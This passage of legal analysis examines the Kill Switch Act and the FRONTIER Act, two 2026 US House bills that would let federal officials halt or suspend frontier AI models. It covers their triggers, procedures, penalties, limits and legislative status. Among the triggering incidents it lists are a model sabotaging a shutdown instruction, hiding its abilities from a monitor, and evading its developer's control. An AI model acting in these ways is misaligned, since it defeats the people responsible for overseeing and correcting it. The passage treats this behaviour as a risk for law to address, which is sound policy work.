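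Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The secretary would first have to determine that a serious incident had occurred outside testing. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day.

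The Kill Switch Act would work better for taking a model offline than for stopping development of the next one. The actions it lists do not include ending a training run, although the list is not exhaustive. The act covers only companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a lab that kept its most powerful model to itself might not be covered.

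The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, comes much closer to the sample order. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under section 8, the secretary of commerce could suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That power covers clauses 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the sample order.

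The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The danger would have to come from a model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A president worried about an escaping model could therefore cite that risk openly instead of having to describe it as theft.

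To stop a lab's training run under this bill, the secretary could issue a provisional order before completing her findings, and without warning if the danger was too close to allow it. The lab would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and she would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and she could renew it only by making new findings. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the named model's outputs, so the lab could not avoid the order by distilling that model.

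The lab would be worse off than under IEEPA in one respect. Except on a constitutional claim, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The lab could lose about six weeks before a judge looked at the secretary's evidence.

Much of the rest of the bill would create the administrative tools for a halt. The largest developers would have to hire government-licensed verifiers, who would report at least every six months and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. Large private developers would have to disclose every owner with a stake of 5% or more. That list would also help a government lawyer look for a foreign interest under IEEPA.

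The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets Commerce raise that number but not lower it. If labs learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Both House bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January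 3, 2027, unless they pass first.

A lab could cite the two bills as evidence that the government lacks a general power to halt AI development. Lieu's office said the government needs clear authority to shut down rogue models. But, as with the COINS Act, support for a new statute is only modest evidence that no older power exists.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, however, would be the only way for anyone in the government, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and no other law would count as permission unless it mentioned the section by name. The drafters would have had less reason to write this if they were sure that other laws gave the president no such power. They may have been thinking mainly of export controls, after what happened to Anthropic in June, but the wording would also cover IEEPA.

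The bill would still leave a gap, because its exclusivity rule applies only to actions that rest at least in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who declared an emergency over the theft of trade secrets could say that his order rested on the theft, not on such a risk. The lab would reply that theft mattered only because of what the thief might do with the model. If that argument failed, the lab would have to return to arguing about who had an interest in its computers.
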